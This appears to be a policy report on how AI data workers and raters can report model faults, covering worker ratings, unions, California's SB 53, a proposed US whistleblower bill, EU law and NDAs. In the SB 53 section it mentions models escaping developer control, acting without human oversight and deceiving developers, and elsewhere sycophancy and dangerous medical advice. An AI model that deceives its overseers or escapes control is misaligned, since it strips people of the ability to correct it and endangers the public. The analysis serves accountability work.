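| None | 4.3% | 2.3 days | $1.96 |
| Bad | 7.1% | 3.7 days | $1.99 |

Customers with good and bad reputations advertised the same pay, about 28 cents a task. Hourly pay differed mostly because badly rated customers' tasks took longer, which a worker can't see in advance. A bad rating was less informative than a good one, since badly rated customers paid about as much per hour as unrated ones.

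This is encouraging evidence that self-interest need not spoil workers' reports. Enough people shared honest information to make the ratings useful, even though they would have earned more by hiding the best customers. But the reviews were anonymous, and the raters knew for certain whether a customer had paid them. The experiment doesn't show whether raters would report a fault in a model that they only half understand, on a platform that tracks their keystrokes.

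Turkopticon's ratings give workers some information about customers and a weak way to impose consequences. When Benson and colleagues asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers how they chose customers, 55 mentioned Turkopticon. If 55% of all workers avoided a bad customer, its work would take about 2.2 times as long (1 / 0.45), and if 90% did, it would take ten times as long. But this only punishes customers who treat workers badly, so an AI company that paid promptly for work on a dangerous chatbot could have excellent ratings.

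### Unions, an ombuds office and outside ratings

Kenyan data workers have formed organisations that deal with employers more directly. One is the Data Labelers Association, whose leaders include Ephantus Kanyugi, who described labelling crime-scene photographs. In 2023, more than 150 workers voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. In 2025, unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators.

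A worker can report a problem to such an organisation, which can take it to a regulator, a court or a newspaper without naming the worker. This gives workers a real power to report to someone independent. But the organisations have no right to see a vendor's records, and they lack the binding contracts with buyers that let the Fair Food Program cut off a grower's sales.

In Germany, the union IG Metall, an industry association and several crowdworking platforms set up an ombuds office in 2017. Its panel has a neutral chair and representatives of workers and platforms. Crowdworkers can take a dispute there if they can't settle it with a participating platform. The office handled only a few dozen cases in its first years, mostly about rejected work and pay. The low number could mean that the platforms that volunteered were fairly good employers, or that few workers knew about the office.

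Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, gives companies up to ten points for pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. The companies don't pay for their ratings, and much of Fairwork's funding has come from the German government through GIZ, so it has less reason than a commercial auditor to please the companies. In 2023 it gave Sama five points.

An AI company could use that rating to spot problems with how Sama treats its staff, but the rating was never meant to cover the people who appear in the data. Sama's labellers later saw intimate footage from Meta's glasses, and the same could have happened at a vendor that scored ten points.

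### What the companies offer

Partnership on AI has published voluntary guidance on what AI companies should ask of vendors, including whether workers have a way to raise complaints. A company that followed it could strengthen workers' power to report to a vendor, but outsiders might not learn what happened to the reports.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, after a dispute over what departing employees could say. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A freelance rater has no shares to lose, but also can't expect as much press coverage.

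Some AI companies also pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. These programs are among the few channels designed for reporting faults in a model. They suit skilled red teamers better than raters, because the company usually specifies which faults it will pay for, and a rater who reports a fault from a confidential project may break an NDA.

The table shows which powers each scheme gives workers or people acting for them.

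| Scheme | Report to someone independent | Access to information | Investigate | Impose consequences | Faults in a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkopticon | Yes, to other workers | Ratings of customers | No | Workers can avoid a customer | No |
| Unions and associations | Yes | What members know | Informally | Through publicity, bargaining or lawsuits | Rarely |
| German ombuds office | Yes | What the parties provide | Yes, for individual disputes | Limited to platforms that joined | No |
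| Fairwork | Yes, in interviews | Published scores | Yes, for working conditions | Through reputation | No |
| Vendor guidance | Not guaranteed | Depends on the company | Company or vendor | Company decides | Mostly no |
| Bug bounties | No | Little | Company | Company decides | Yes |

The schemes that are independent of the companies deal almost entirely with labour complaints, and the only one designed for reporting faults in models belongs to the companies. A rater who finds a dangerous answer and wants to report it to someone independent has to look to the law.

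### California's law and the workers it leaves out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the most specific law of this kind in force in the United States. Its whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

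The law protects only a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An in-house red teamer who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon should qualify. Most other employees do not, and neither do independent contractors. A vendor's salaried red teamer might argue that they qualify too, because the definition doesn't specify whose employee is meant, but the ban on retaliation binds only the frontier developer, not the vendor.

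Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, explains that early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. That change excluded nearly all the data workers who might otherwise have benefited.

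The kinds of danger that a covered employee can report are also narrow. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
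- escape the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that recommends dangerous doses of medicine to one patient after another would not qualify, no matter how many it harmed in total. Sycophancy and leaks of private images would not qualify either.

A covered employee can also report that the company has broken SB 53. The law now requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. This duty partly closes the legal gap that the California expert group noticed, because the state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest large developers and a much smaller share for the leading ones.

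The protection is good for the few people it covers. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. If they sue over retaliation, they need to show only that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company, send them monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with directors every quarter. The updates would help reduce the silence that discouraged people at Boeing, but the company still investigates itself. The attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports starting in 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how often people use these rights.

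Employees who don't meet the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law also excludes contractors, and that it protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that are legal.

### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would help US data workers much more. Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered almost the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

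That amendment was still not law in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill the full House had passed with a version that had passed only a Senate committee. US freelance raters can't rely on the protections until Congress enacts them.

The original bill already covers current and former independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues describe protection for contractors as an improvement in the amendment. The bill also defines an employer as anyone who pays the worker, including a subcontractor. So if a vendor in Texas removed a freelance rater from its projects for reporting a dangerous model, she could bring a claim against the vendor.

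The bill's test for danger is broader than California's. A worker could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum of 50 victims. Repeated advice to take a dangerous dose could well meet that test. The worker would need only a reasonable belief, so she would still be protected if she turned out to be wrong.

But the bill protects reports that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to such a danger, not reports of the danger alone. Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the worker had nothing to report. This would be a particular problem for raters, who rarely learn how a company responded.

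Remedies may also be too small for people on short projects. A worker who wins would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If a vendor drops a rater who earns $500 a week when she has two weeks of work left, she loses $1,000, and the vendor would owe her $2,000 plus any other compensation. Johnson and colleagues found that laws against retaliation worked better when courts could impose punitive damages. Gitau and colleagues want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, or up to $200 million for one that brings in $20 billion.

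More importantly, the bill would probably not cover a case like Sama's, where the client ended its contract after workers spoke out, because an AI company doesn't pay its vendor's workers and so is generally not their employer. Gitau and colleagues would extend the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence the whistleblower's work through a written contract.

The bill also does not require anyone to investigate the reported danger. The labour department would investigate the retaliation, but a regulator that received the warning about the model could ignore it.

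Congress might weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models. Depending on the final wording, Congress could remove California's protection for employees and create the first US authority with a clear power to stop a model's release.

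### What European law adds

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group than SB 53. It covers employees, self-employed people, and anyone working under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers, so a vendor's raters could qualify. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who reasonably believe that what they report is true. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. National authorities must follow up diligently and normally give feedback within three months. In some cases, such as imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go to the press.

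The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models, has accepted anonymous reports through its website since November 2025. The Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate its model and impose fines. This ties the power to report model faults more closely to the powers to investigate and impose consequences than anything in US law does.

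However, a fault in a model doesn't always mean that its developer has breached the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious, large-scale risks, but the act doesn't require every answer to be correct. A rater who saw one bad answer would find it hard to know whether the developer had broken a rule.

Protection for workers outside the EU is uncertain. The directive's preamble says nationality shouldn't matter, and the AI Office can read a report from anywhere, but protection from retaliation depends on the national laws and courts of EU countries. If a German company fired someone in Berlin for reporting its model, a German court could help. It would have far more difficulty stopping a Kenyan vendor from dropping a freelancer in Nairobi.

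### When a company can enforce an NDA

Whether a company can enforce an NDA against a worker who reports to an authority depends on who the worker is, which authority receives the report and what the report is about.

| Law | Who can report despite an NDA | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 |
| US trade secrets law | Employees and contractors | Confidential disclosure to an official or lawyer about suspected lawbreaking |
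| EU directive | Employees, freelancers and suppliers' workers | Breaches of the EU rules it covers |
| Proposed US bill | Employees and contractors | Not law as of mid-October 2026 |

The US trade secrets rule, which dates from 2016, is the most useful of these for American contractors today. But it only protects them from liability for revealing a trade secret. It doesn't stop a vendor from ending their work, and it doesn't cover reports of a danger that isn't illegal.

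The hardest case is therefore a serious fault that breaks no law. A US contractor who reports one to an official may have no clear statutory defence if the vendor claims she broke her contract. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to ban contract terms that discourage reporting, as US financial regulators already do, instead of only making them unenforceable afterwards. A ban would help workers who would never risk testing an NDA in court.

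### A contractor in Nairobi

Suppose that a freelance rater in Nairobi works through a vendor on an American company's chatbot. She notices that it recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine when people ask in Swahili, although its English answers are safe. She has signed an NDA, but she knows which company made the chatbot. These are her main options:

| Whom she could tell | What would protect her | Who would have to act |
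|---|---|---|
| Her supervisor at the vendor | Very little, because she is a freelancer | Nobody, unless the vendor's contract requires it |
| The AI company | Nothing specific | Nobody, in most cases |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing in SB 53 | The office may read her report but doesn't have to |
| The EU's AI Office | The directive on paper, but it is hard to enforce in Kenya | The office could investigate if it suspected a breach |
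| A workers' association or union | Its promise to keep her name secret | It could pass on the warning but not order a repair |
| A journalist | Almost nothing | Nobody |

Her supervisor is the obvious person to tell, but might worry that the report would delay the project. If the vendor employed her, Kenyan law would give her some protection against dismissal for complaining about her employer. But a court might not treat a warning about an American client's chatbot as a complaint about her employer.

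She could also write to the AI company herself. When frontier developers release a model, SB 53 requires them to publish a way for people to contact them. But the law doesn't require them to answer, and the anonymous process with monthly updates is only for covered employees.

California's Office of Emergency Services lets the public report critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The bad dose would not count as a critical safety incident. Even a model giving usable instructions for a biological weapon would generally not count unless someone was harmed or the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

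If her message did reveal a real critical safety incident, the company would have to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people were in immediate danger. A contractor's warning can therefore trigger a legal duty even though the law doesn't protect the contractor, but this applies only to the worst incidents.

The proposed US bill might not help data workers abroad even if it passed. It covers contractors but doesn't mention people working outside the US, and US courts usually assume that a law applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to apply another US whistleblower law to a Siemens employee in China for that reason.

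Kenyan courts may offer more in the long run. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former moderators to sue Meta there, even though Sama had hired them. A rater who lost her work might therefore be able to sue an American company in Nairobi, but she would need money, a lawyer and probably several years.

If the chatbot is public, her safest choice is probably to tell a workers' organisation which question to ask and in which language. Its staff could ask the public version the question several times, have a doctor check the answers, and send the results to the AI company and the EU's AI Office as their own test. They would not need her name or any confidential documents. If the model is unreleased, they can't repeat the test, and someone with access to the model has to be willing to check its answers.
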